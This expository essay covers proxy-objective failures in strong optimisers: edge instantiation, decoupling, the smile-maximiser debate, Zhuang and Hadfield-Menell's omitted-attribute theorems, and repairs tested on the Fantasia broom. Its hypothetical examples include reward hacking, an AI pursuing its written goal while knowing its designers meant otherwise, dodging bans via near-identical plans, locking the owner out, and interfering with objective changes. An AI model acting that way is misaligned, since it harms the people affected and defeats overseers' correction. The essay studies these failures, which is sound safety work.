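# Extreme solutions and diverging proxies: two predicted failures of strong optimisers

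## What do the two predictions say?

An optimiser is any process or system that searches among options and selects those that score highly on some objective. A chess program searches among moves, and the training of a neural network searches among values for millions of numerical settings. The people who build optimisers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they use a measurable substitute, which usually works. Since the early 2000s, some AI safety researchers have argued that this will stop working once the optimiser is powerful enough, and they have made two related predictions about how it will fail. Edge instantiation is the prediction that the best-scoring option will lie at an extreme of what is possible, where people would find it strange or bad. Decoupling is the prediction that a measure which tracks the designers' wishes under a weak search will stop tracking them under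 a strong one.

The standard illustration is a machine whose designers want human happiness but tell it to produce smiles. Human happiness is the intended objective, V, which is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down. The number of smiles is the proxy objective, U, which the machine maximises. The machine's solution space is the set of all options it can reach, whether these are plans, outputs or outcomes.

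While the machine is weak, its solution space is small. It can perhaps tell jokes or fix things that make people miserable, but it can get more smiles only by making people happier, so U and V go up together. Later, with the same objective, the machine becomes far more capable and can build things molecule by molecule. A microscopic smiling shape now counts as much as a face and uses almost no material. The option with the highest U fills every reachable part of space with such shapes. The people whose happiness mattered are gone, because their bodies and their planet are usable matter too.

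### Where the maximum lies, and when a search gets there

Edge instantiation is a claim about x* alone, where x* is the option in the solution space S with the highest U. The claim is that, for most objectives people would think to write down and a rich enough S, x* will lie at an extreme (the smallest possible smiles, in the largest possible number) and V(x*) will be low. It does not involve time or growth.

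The decoupling prediction compares two searches that use the same U. Suppose a system's solution space grows from S₁ to a larger S₂ that contains everything in S₁. The best attainable U cannot fall, because every old option is still available, but the V of the chosen option can. Let V₀ be the value of never switching the machine on. The severe form of the prediction is that the best-scoring option in S₁ can have a V well above V₀ while the best-scoring option in S₂ has a V far below it. In a milder form, U keeps rising but V stops rising with it. Researchers call it overoptimisation when raising U further lowers V. A context change is a shift, such as this growth in the solution space, after which a system that behaved well behaves badly with no change to its objective.

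Edge instantiation is about where the maximum of U lies, and decoupling is about when the search reaches it. If the search could have reached the tiny shapes on the first day, the makers would have seen the failure then. A wider search would have done no harm if the best-scoring option had been a world of happy people, because it would have found that world.

The early good behaviour in this story need not be a pretence. Making people truly happy yields more smiles than doing nothing, even if only something like one part in 10³⁰ of the number physically possible. It is a local peak in U, though a very low one, and a search limited to nearby solutions will stay there. But more smiles need not mean more happiness, since the highest peak in U contains no happiness at all.

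Either prediction could hold without the other. A search in a small simulated world may reach a bizarre extreme without an early period of good behaviour. A proxy may also diverge from V at options that look ordinary, if the search is picking out random errors in U.

### The dispute over smiles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something close to the smile machine in earnest. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he could picture a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines an emotion instead: love for all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would then hard-wire the result as the values of much more intelligent ones. Hibbard noticed one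 extreme solution himself. A machine that maximised average happiness, he warned, might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. (An average goes up when the low scores drop out.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected to the draft in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), a message to a public mailing list on 5 June. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognise human expressions better than people do, so no molecular smiley will fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he objected more sharply that the scenario needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a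 human one.

In his first reply under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a young machine cannot tile a galaxy, so nobody can mark that outcome as "not a smile" until it is too late. Yudkowsky's second reply (2006), on 12 June, distinguished telling things apart from sorting them. Any program can tell two pictures apart because their pixels differ, but sorting them into smiles and non-smiles requires a rule. Suppose the trainers mark three smiles as plus and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as minus. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits these examples perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. In his view, extra computing power cannot decide between the rules because the examples do not contain the answer.

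Hibbard (2006) gave his best response three days later, in his message of 15 June. People broadly agree about how to classify things, since otherwise they could not understand one another. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the same consensus if it were reinforced for agreeing with people.

Whether a learning system picks up the human concept is an empirical matter, and Yudkowsky's examples establish only that it could pick up a different one. This is a good reply to the argument about classification, but the argument about extremes survives it. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) granted Hibbard a perfect classifier, which accepts exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A powerful enough machine would still wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004 so that human agreement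 would train the machine's idea of happiness, but Yudkowsky thought the objection still applied, because the easiest source of agreement need not be a programmer who means it.

### Bostrom, Russell and Goodhart

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the failure its best-known name, perverse instantiation, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term for cases where a system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote the goal. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher retells the book's version of the smile case. A superintelligence with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent smile. If its programmers had ruled out direct interference with the muscles, it would stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

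Katja Grace (2014), in the reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, traces the idea to genies and King Midas, and says it had been applied to AI by 1947, in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*. Bostrom's definition is looser than edge instantiation. People run searches partly to find solutions they had not thought of, and many of these are welcome, so low V is a better test of failure than a departure from what the designers pictured.

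Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a reason to expect extremes in particular. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He described this as the moral of the genie stories, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In the smile case, U counts smiles and ignores their size. Smaller smiles leave material for more smiles, so size goes to its minimum. Russell claimed only that this happens often, and establishing when neglected variables must reach their limits takes a proof.

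A participant in Grace's reading group connected Russell's remark with perverse instantiation and asked whether there was more information about it happening in practice. The question was fair, since Hibbard's critics had offered him thought experiments and Russell had made a general observation about optimisation.

Yudkowsky brought these ideas together in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He coined the term edge instantiation there and treated the problem as a special case of a wider one, which he called Goodhart's curse after a law from monetary economics. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a regulator requires banks to hold 3% capital reserves under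 an exact definition, accountants will arrange the balance sheets to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to which banks are sound.

In the banking case the trouble comes from people responding to the rule, but in Yudkowsky's version it arises even if nobody responds. A hard search for high U is partly a search for places where U overstates V, and it will find them whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. When the proxy is a learning system's reward, researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

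### What the predictions claim

Yudkowsky and those who follow him claim that strong optimisers systematically tend towards extreme solutions, which is a stronger claim than that instructions are vague. A maximiser picks the option that scores highest, so if the highest-scoring options are extreme, we should expect an odd result every time. If vagueness were the only problem, the machine would in effect pick at random from everything that counts as a smile, and the result would be odd only sometimes.

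The tendency should be strongest in the most capable systems, because they search the largest spaces, including options that no designer has pictured. It should also persist after simple patches, because if designers forbid one extreme, the new maximum is likely to lie at another. When Bostrom's programmers protected the facial muscles, for example, the new maximum involved the unprotected brain. A less obvious fix might still work.

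The argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or to misread its instructions. Genies in folklore twist a wish to show the danger of rash wishing, but the smile machine has no such motive. In a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, Bostrom allows that the AI may understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something else. Its final goal is still the one they wrote. Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because a system can accurately model what people want and still select its actions by a different standard.

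Both predictions assume that high intelligence has no necessary connection with benevolence, a view Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. A reader who rejects this view, and thinks a clever enough system would adopt the intended goal by itself, has little reason to accept either prediction. The predictions would also be unconvincing if V were simple enough to write down in full, because U would then equal V and the most extreme solution would be the best one.

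### Optimisation strength and capability

Words such as "strong" and "powerful" can refer to two properties, which the smile story does not separate. Capability is how wide a range of options a system can find and carry out. Optimisation strength is how far selection moves the result away from what an unoptimised baseline would produce. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The smile machine maximises at full force throughout, while its capability grows. The story therefore cannot show what happens when optimisation strength increases and capability stays fixed, or when capability grows at a fixed optimisation strength.

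Experimenters can vary the strength of selection and the capability of the model separately. Suppose a language model writes answers, and a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an answer is, serves as the proxy. With a single answer there is no selection. If the experimenter draws a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, selection is much stronger, but the language model is no more capable. This procedure is called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers drawn. The experimenter could instead keep n at a hundred and use a more capable language model, which widens the range of answers without changing the selection rule.

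Increasing n and using a more capable model might each cause decoupling, or only one of them might. If quality falls as n grows, then optimising harder for a flawed proxy does damage. That result wouldn't show whether a more capable model would do worse at the same n. It might even do better, since more of its hundred answers would be good.

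## Why would the best-scoring solution lie at an extreme?

Edge instantiation is a claim about where an objective has its maximum, and for the simplest objectives, geometry shows that an extreme point is at least as good as any other. Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. Its stocks of wood and labour limit what it can make in a week, and the possible combinations form a polygon on a graph. Profit is linear, meaning that each extra table adds one fixed sum and each extra chair adds another. From any point inside the polygon, the workshop can make a small change that raises profit and still be inside, so no interior point is best. Along an edge, profit either rises towards one end or stays level, so one of the two corners is at least as good as any point between them, and the highest profit can therefore be reached at a corner.

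The argument holds for any number of variables. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. Jensen (2004) states in *Nonlinear Programming* that if a linear program's best value is finite, at least one extreme point of its feasible set (the options that satisfy every constraint) is an optimum.

At a corner in many dimensions, most quantities tend to be zero. If a linear program has a best solution and m constraints, not counting the rule that no quantity can be negative, then it has a best solution with at most m non-zero quantities. An early application chose from 77 foods to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, with no weight given to variety. With nine requirements, at least one cheapest diet contains at most nine foods.

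George Dantzig, who devised the standard method for solving linear programs in 1947, later tried to apply it to his own diet, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025). In a possibly embellished version told in teaching material, the program's first answer included several litres of vinegar a day. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer relied on about 200 bouillon cubes. Yudkowsky predicts that simple patches will fail in the same way on a far more powerful optimiser.

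NEOS Guide's teaching page *The Diet Problem* includes a version small enough to solve by hand. A serving of corn costs 18 cents, milk 23 cents and bread 5 cents, and the day's food must supply at least 2,000 calories and 5,000 units of vitamin A. With no limit on servings, the cheapest menu is ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, at $2.91, with no corn. NEOS Guide explains that modellers may limit servings to improve the quality of the menu. With a limit of ten servings of each food, the cheapest menu is ten of milk, ten of bread and about two of corn, at $3.15. The limit adds some variety, but bread is now exactly at its limit, and corn is included only to make up the missing calories.

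### When neglected variables go to their limits

An objective with a peak inside the feasible region behaves differently. If soup tastes best with six grams of salt and the cook has a kilogram, the best soup is at neither limit. Likewise, the function −(x − 3)² − (y − 2)², on a square where x and y each run from 0 to 10, is highest at (3, 2), well away from every edge. (Goals that name a target value have this shape, at least on paper.)

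A solution on the boundary need not be strange. Suppose x and y cannot be negative and their squares can sum to at most 100, so the feasible region is a quarter of a disc. The sum x + y is highest at about (7.07, 7.07), which is on the curved boundary but is an even split between x and y. The outcome people want is often on a boundary too, because a good use of scarce resources rarely leaves any idle. Edge instantiation requires, more specifically, that the things people care about but left out of the objective end up at their limits.

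Russell remarked that neglected variables often go to extremes. An optimiser pushes a neglected variable towards an extreme when that variable uses up something that could raise the score, such as wood, money or time. It goes all the way to the limit only if each further step still raises the score. If the variable has no connection with the variables in the objective, every value of it scores the same. For example, a system that maximises table production could paint the workshop any colour, and nothing would push the colour to an extreme.

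The Alignment Forum essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes Russell's remark and calls it "not immediately obvious". In its example, an AI that makes widgets can produce 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. According to the essay, Russell's claim is probably true when maximisation takes the objective's own variables to values that would not occur naturally, and less clearly true when plausible values are enough. This seems right, because going from 10 widgets to 15 disturbs little else in the world, while making 10⁶⁰ would take resources from nearly everything.

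In *Optimization Tradecraft*, a collection of advice for people who build optimisation models, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) observe that any continuous function looks linear in a small enough neighbourhood. (Strictly, the function must also be smooth.) They add that costs and technologies probably show nonlinear effects across widely varying magnitudes. Designers who have seen only the ordinary range may therefore write down a linear formula, even though the corner where it gives the highest score lies far outside that range. A system that maximises actual profit will stop short of that corner, because the market for chairs becomes saturated. But if the designers made the formula itself the objective, the corner still has the highest score.

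### A model with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when neglected variables must go to their limits and when this does harm. (They write U for the human's utility, which is V in the smile example, and Ũ for the proxy, which is U in that example.) In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and raising any of them raises V. Raising an attribute also uses up some of a shared resource, and states that would need more than the available amount are infeasible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

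The designers cannot list everything they value, so the proxy U depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). U rises whenever one of those J attributes rises. An optimiser starts from some initial state and moves continuously through feasible states until U approaches its upper limit, or grows without bound if it has none. The designers know nothing else about the optimiser's path.

If the optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute missing from U is at its floor there (Theorem 1). The proof is by contradiction. If a missing attribute, k, were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower k slightly and use the freed resource to raise some attribute j that U does count. The new state would be feasible and have a higher U, because U rises with j and does not depend on k. The supposed final state would therefore not have had the highest U.

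This proof does not depend on the rate of exchange between k and j. Giving up a lot of k for slightly more j still raises U, so the optimiser makes that trade. This is edge instantiation for the omitted attributes, and it holds for every proxy of this kind and every optimisation method.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and point out that the final state may still be optimal. Suppose people value apples and pears equally, V is the number of apples plus the number of pears, and there is room to grow ten fruits in all. Optimising a proxy that counts only apples drives pears to zero, but V stays at ten, so this extreme solution leaves no one worse off.

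Theorem 2 gives the condition for harm. Choose any level of value u, however low, and consider all the feasible states whose V is at least u. The condition is that this set must be compact for every choice of u, which in this setting means that it does not run off to infinity in any direction. Anyone who changes the world far enough, whichever way they go, arrives at something impossible or something worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any omitted attribute there is a threshold such that, when the attribute's floor is below the threshold, optimising the proxy ends with V at u or lower. (If U climbs only in fits and starts, the guarantee is weaker: V keeps returning to u or below, but it may recover in between.)

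The proof extends the exchange argument. Compactness guarantees that, among the acceptable states (those with V of at least u), some state has the highest U. Starting from that state, suppose we lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that U counts. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and has a higher U than any acceptable state. An optimiser that keeps raising U must therefore leave the acceptable region.

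The converse also holds. If the condition fails, then for at least one incomplete proxy the optimiser can follow a path along which U goes as high as it can while V keeps returning to an acceptable level. The fruit example fails the condition because, if negative pears made sense, people could swap pears for apples forever with no loss of value.

What usually makes the condition hold is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the rate at which V rises with it, divided by the rate at which it uses up the resource. This is roughly the value of spending a little more on that attribute now. They show that the condition holds if three things are true:

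- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and falls towards zero;
- V and the use of the resource are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

### Four attributes and one budget

Their own example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as U.

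In this example, no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with a simple ranking that scores (1, 1, 7, 7) on revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being. The squares of these scores already sum to the limit of 100, so raising one attribute requires lowering another. The table follows one path along the limit, on which revenue and engagement rise together while diversity and well-being fall together. The last column shows how much diversity and well-being the site loses for each small additional unit of U.

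| State | U | V | Loss per further unit of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.47 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | nothing left to lose |

U rises throughout, while V rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The proxy never changes, and it works well at first because the site is short of revenue and engagement but has plenty of diversity. Anyone who tested the system only up to U = 10 would see U and V rise together. Diminishing returns are enough to cause decoupling in this model, which includes no deception, noise or measurement error.

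The fall is modest, though. V drops below its starting value of 16 only after U passes 14, and U cannot go above 14.14. On this path, the system does more harm than good only in about the last 1% of the proxy's climb. Counting more attributes in the proxy raises the final V. If U counts J of the four attributes and weights them equally, the final V is 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Leaving out a single attribute therefore gives a worse outcome than the best possible, but a better one than never switching the system on.

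That is much milder than Theorem 2, where omitting even one attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The difference comes from the floors. The sum of squares fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only if the floors are at zero or higher, although they present the example as one that meets the theorem's conditions. Below zero the squares grow again, so a diversity of −7 would use as much attention as a diversity of 7, and an optimiser would gain nothing by pushing past zero. The example is good evidence that V can start to fall while U is still rising, but it cannot show that the loss is unlimited.

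### Changing the proxy along the way

In the table, raising revenue plus engagement increased V until (5, 5, 5, 5) and reduced it afterwards, which suggests that the designers should have replaced the proxy by that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine this remedy after a simpler one, in which the optimiser must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in U is then an equal gain in V, but the rule can also prevent any gain. In the recommender example, revenue plus engagement cannot rise while diversity and well-being are held at 7, so V stays at 16. The rule is also hard to apply, because the designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they could not list.

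In the interactive version, a human inspects the state at regular intervals and either sends a new proxy or switches the machine off. Without further assumptions, the best outcome the human can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the machine off immediately. Otherwise, the optimiser might destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute while adding almost nothing to one that U counts. This would raise U, and the human could not react in time to prevent the damage.

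So they add the assumption that the optimiser is efficient. It may take resources from diversity to raise revenue, but it wastes none, and it changes no attribute more than the gain in U requires. Under this assumption, they prove that some proxies are safe for small steps. If the human builds U from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and these are strictly higher than the rest, then every efficient move that raises U within some neighbourhood of that state also raises V. The human can then choose attributes again from the new state, and V keeps improving until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

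Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. Revenue and engagement then each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of 1/14, so the designers' original proxy is the right one to use. Once all four are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the human should stop.

Combining frequent updates with protection for the omitted attributes gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and all other attributes stay fixed. If V and the constraint are suitably smooth and curved, the process converges to the best feasible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the first step can trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises V to 18. The second step trades well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises V to its maximum of 20.

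These guarantees require somebody to know which attributes matter most at the moment, including attributes like well-being that were left out because they were so hard to measure, though nobody has to write down a complete V. The optimiser must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. The result makes a good case for revising objectives often where those conditions hold, but it gives no assurance about a system that moves much faster than its overseers.

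### Which real quantities meet the conditions?

Many things people value compete for a shared resource. Items on a screen compete for space, and public services compete for money. On a large enough scale, as in the smile machine's case, almost everything competes for matter and energy. But the model makes the stronger assumption that raising any attribute always leaves less for the others, which is often false. A haulage firm that counts only deliveries still has to let its drivers sleep, because exhausted drivers crash. Cutting their rest below a certain point frees no capacity, so the exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 fails and rest stays above its floor. The firm will still choose the amount of rest that maximises deliveries, which may be less than is good for the drivers, so they can lose out even when the solution isn't extreme.

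Where attributes do compete, the size of the loss depends on how bad it is for an attribute to reach its minimum. A website with no diversity is dull, but losing something essential that has no substitute can do far more damage than the figures for the recommender suggest. Suppose two units of supplies are divided between food and water, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of its amount. Each halving then lowers the value by the same amount, and the value falls without limit as the supply approaches zero. An equal split gives a total value, V, of 0. Let U count only the value of food. At 1.95 units of food and 0.05 of water, U is 0.67 and V is −2.3. At 1.999 and 0.001, U rises only to 0.69, while V falls to −6.2. A complete optimiser of U would still replace the last of the water with food, even though this raises U very little.

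This example satisfies the condition in Theorem 2 even though the quantity of water never goes below zero. An attribute can therefore be dangerous without being unbounded, but it must be something people cannot do without, and the optimiser must be able to take nearly all of it. "Arbitrarily low" is an idealisation, and the practical question is whether V at the floor is lower than V₀, the value of never switching the machine on.

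Both theorems also assume that optimisation runs to completion. A real search may stop when the remaining gains are too small to notice, which in the food example would leave some water in place. The model also lets the optimiser move freely between feasible states, but many real changes cannot be undone. A system with an imperfect model of the world may therefore do well to avoid states it cannot leave, and extreme states are plausibly harder to leave than ordinary ones. This is a fair reason to expect some caution, but the system would be protecting options that might raise U later, which may not include the ones people care about. It would also have less reason for caution as its model of the world improved.

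The floors depend on what the system can do. A program that ranks videos cannot affect the water supply, so for that program the lowest reachable level of water is the present one, and leaving water out of U does no harm. A system that controls reservoirs can push the level much lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the floors fixed in each instance of their model and do not study growth in capability, but their theorem suggests that as a system gains control over more of the world, the floors of more omitted attributes fall low enough to matter, and a proxy whose omissions were harmless can become dangerous.

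## Can the goal be rewritten so that its best solution is ordinary?

The obvious response to a badly chosen objective is to choose a better one. Researchers often test such repairs on a story from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Nate Soares, who directed Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He treats the broom as a computer program that predicts how well each available action would score and picks one that scores highly.

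Suppose the score is the number of litres poured into the cauldron. Four thousand buckets then score higher than four, and the dryness of the floor, which the score omits, falls to its minimum. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a condition under which this leaves people worse off than before. Some feature missing from the proxy must start above its minimum, and every reachable state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, this one can hold even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The example meets Neth's condition if the workshop ends up under water. But if the floor has a large drain, the worst the broom can do is leave a puddle, and the owner may still be glad to have a full cauldron.

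### Forbidding the flood

After the first flood, the designers might forbid the broom to move more than 50 kilograms in total. The broom could then build small helpers to carry the water, moving less than 50 kilograms itself. If the designers ban helpers, the broom could pay a neighbour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. When designers penalise the best plan, the new best plan is often the most similar one that escapes the penalty, because whatever made the old plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too. The essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a banned behaviour probably scored highly, because the AI was attempting it.

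In Arbital's longer example, an AI that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers ban heroin, and the next plan uses cocaine. Later plans involve a new drug not on the banned list, an outside machine that administers heroin, and an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After the last ban, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

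A prohibition does work when the designers can check every alternative. Arbital's example is noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square leaves no other square that is almost the centre. A broom that can only dip a bucket and pour it out is in nearly the same position. The objection therefore applies only when there are many options and the search looks for anything that leads to the goal.

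A person who had heard two or three of these bans would guess that the owner wants a dry workshop, and a learning system might guess it too. According to Arbital, a list of bad examples probably cannot convey so much. "Poisonous" is one word, but it covers a very complicated set of molecules, and a list of known poisons would not reveal all of it. Only a test could settle this, as in Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky. Designers can also replace the proxy repeatedly as conditions change, if they can keep up with the system.

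One commenter on Arbital's page accepted the argument but doubted that it mattered. He thought nobody was likely to build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as a reason to avoid explicit goals altogether. The reply suggested that the real disagreement was about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

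### Making success all-or-nothing

If the score is litres of water, more water is always better. The designers could instead award 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, so that four thousand buckets score no more than four. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, slides for a talk at Stanford, points out that the broom would still have an incentive to go further. It cannot be certain that the cauldron is full. It chooses by expected score, which for this goal is the probability that the cauldron is full, so it prefers 99.99% to 99.9%. Soares adds that a broom with spare resources will always look for ways to use them to raise that probability. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching water.

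The more reliable plan gains only 0.0009. In his slides, Yudkowsky suggests how the owner might score the same events: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000 for a death, and a great many other terms. If the plan has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a flood, that lowers the owner's score by 0.001 on average, more than the plan gains. The broom's score has no penalty for flooding, so the broom chooses the more reliable plan.

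This objection applies even if the broom does not maximise exactly. Soares calls the broom's search "sorta-argmax", because the broom has no time to evaluate every action and need only find one that scores relatively well. But the search must be precise enough to detect a difference of 0.0009. A broom whose predictions are accurate only to the nearest percentage point could not tell the two plans apart, so it would have no reason to prefer the extreme one.

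Penalising effort would also help. Suppose the plain bucket plan works with probability 0.999, and each helper guarding the cauldron cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. The first helper adds 0.0009 to the expected score, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If the penalty is 0.0001 per helper, the broom builds only one. If the penalty is a million times smaller, it builds seven. A very small penalty can limit the response because an all-or-nothing goal leaves so little to gain. A broom that scores by the litre can gain more than any fixed penalty takes away if it can find enough water.

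The penalty discourages only what it applies to. Locking the owner out of the workshop might protect the cauldron as well as a helper would, and it would take the broom almost no effort. If the broom has spare resources and no other use for them, it gives up nothing by using them, so every gain it can detect is worth pursuing.

### Aiming at a target amount

The goal could also have a peak in the middle, like the recipe with six grams of salt. Say the owner wants exactly 100 litres in the cauldron. If w is the number of litres it holds, the score is −(w − 100)², which peaks at 100. A flood that overfills the cauldron now scores very badly.

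If the broom knew exactly what w would be, nothing further would follow. But pouring is imprecise, and water leaks and evaporates, so the broom has to compare expected scores. Let m be the average amount a plan produces. The error w − 100 is the sum of (w − m), which is the random variation around the average, and (m − 100), which is the bias. Squaring the sum and taking the average gives

E[(w − 100)²] = E[(w − m)²] + 2(m − 100)·E[w − m] + (m − 100)².

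The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the variance of w. Therefore

expected score = −variance − bias².

The broom can remove the bias by pouring the right amount, which is all the owner had in mind. After that, it can raise its score only by reducing the variance. A plan that averages 100 litres with a standard deviation of 2 litres scores −4. Fitting a lid and sealing the leaks might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 litres and raise the score to −0.01. To raise it further, the broom must control rarer disturbances, including people who want to use the water. The amount of water stays ordinary, but pushing the variance towards zero may take extreme control over the surroundings.

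The result doesn't depend on squaring, because any smooth score with a rounded peak at 100 also penalises spread around the peak. The designers could flatten the peak by awarding full marks for anything between 95 and 105 litres, but this makes the goal all-or-nothing again, and the broom would try to raise the probability that the volume lands in that range.

Variance control can be harmless, as when the broom puts a lid on the cauldron. The possible gain also shrinks quickly as the variance falls. Once the standard deviation is 0.1 litres, removing all the remaining variance can add only 0.01 to the score, so a modest penalty for interference would outweigh the gain. A time limit also helps, because a broom that must have 100 litres ready at noon has no reason to control what happens afterwards and so has far fewer threats to remove than one that must keep 100 litres there forever.

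### Accepting any plan that is good enough

With the repairs so far, the broom still picks the highest-scoring plan it finds. A satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.999 and the bucket plan reaches it, the broom can carry out that plan and gains nothing by improving it.

This weakens the objection considerably. The goal still permits the broom to flood the room, because that plan also passes the threshold, but it doesn't favour flooding over using the buckets. Whether the result is ordinary depends on how a plan is chosen from the acceptable ones.

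The broom might consider plans in a fixed order and carry out the first that passes. If the simplest physical actions come first, it will probably fetch a few buckets. It might instead pick at random among the plans that pass, and then the outcome depends on how many of them are harmful. Or some component of the program might have its own objective, as in Soares's example of a subprocess that optimises the system's memory use. "Turn on the tap" takes less memory to store than "turn on the tap, watch the level and turn it off at the brim", so a component that minimises memory would select the first plan, which causes a flood. An acceptable plan might also be to build a second machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron, which would bring back the original problem.

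These are reasons to inspect the whole system, but they do not amount to a general tendency towards extremes. They require a component that optimises strongly, and harmful plans that the search can reach. The level of the threshold matters too: if the designers demand 0.999999 and no ordinary plan is that reliable, only extreme plans will pass. (Designers can also leave the goal alone and limit how hard the system searches, which is a separate approach.)

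### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty lowers a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world, and is meant to cover all harms without a separate ban for each. In Yudkowsky's version, the broom scores 1 minus the impact if the cauldron is full, and 0 minus the impact if it is empty. It is hard to define impact so that four buckets count for little and a flood counts for a lot.

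His first attempt penalises the broom for each thing its actions affect. This could work if the broom has a crude picture of the world. But a broom that understands gravity will predict that every movement affects every particle, so every plan gets the same penalty.

The second attempt measures a plan's impact by adding up how far each thing ends up from where it would have been if the broom had done nothing. Yudkowsky lists three ways this could fail. The first is offsetting, where a machine that cures a patient's cancer could lower its measured impact by making sure the patient still dies. Similarly, the broom could fill the cauldron and then stop anyone from using the water, because nobody would have used it if the cauldron had stayed empty. The second is chaos. Small actions soon change the weather completely, so the air molecules will end up elsewhere anyway, and the broom can move them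 wherever it likes with little increase in its measured impact. The third is stasis, where the machine works to make everything look as though it had never acted.

The impact penalty causes both offsetting and stasis. Once the cauldron is full, the broom can raise its score only by lowering the measured impact, so the designers have given it a new quantity to push to an extreme. How far it can push depends again on its abilities, because a broom that can only carry buckets cannot hold the rest of the world in place.

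The impact penalty need not be exact if the goal is all-or-nothing. A flood that adds 0.0009 to the probability of success scores lower than the buckets if its penalty is at least 0.001 larger. A crude measure may therefore prevent the obvious flood, but it would not prevent a harmful plan with a low measured impact.

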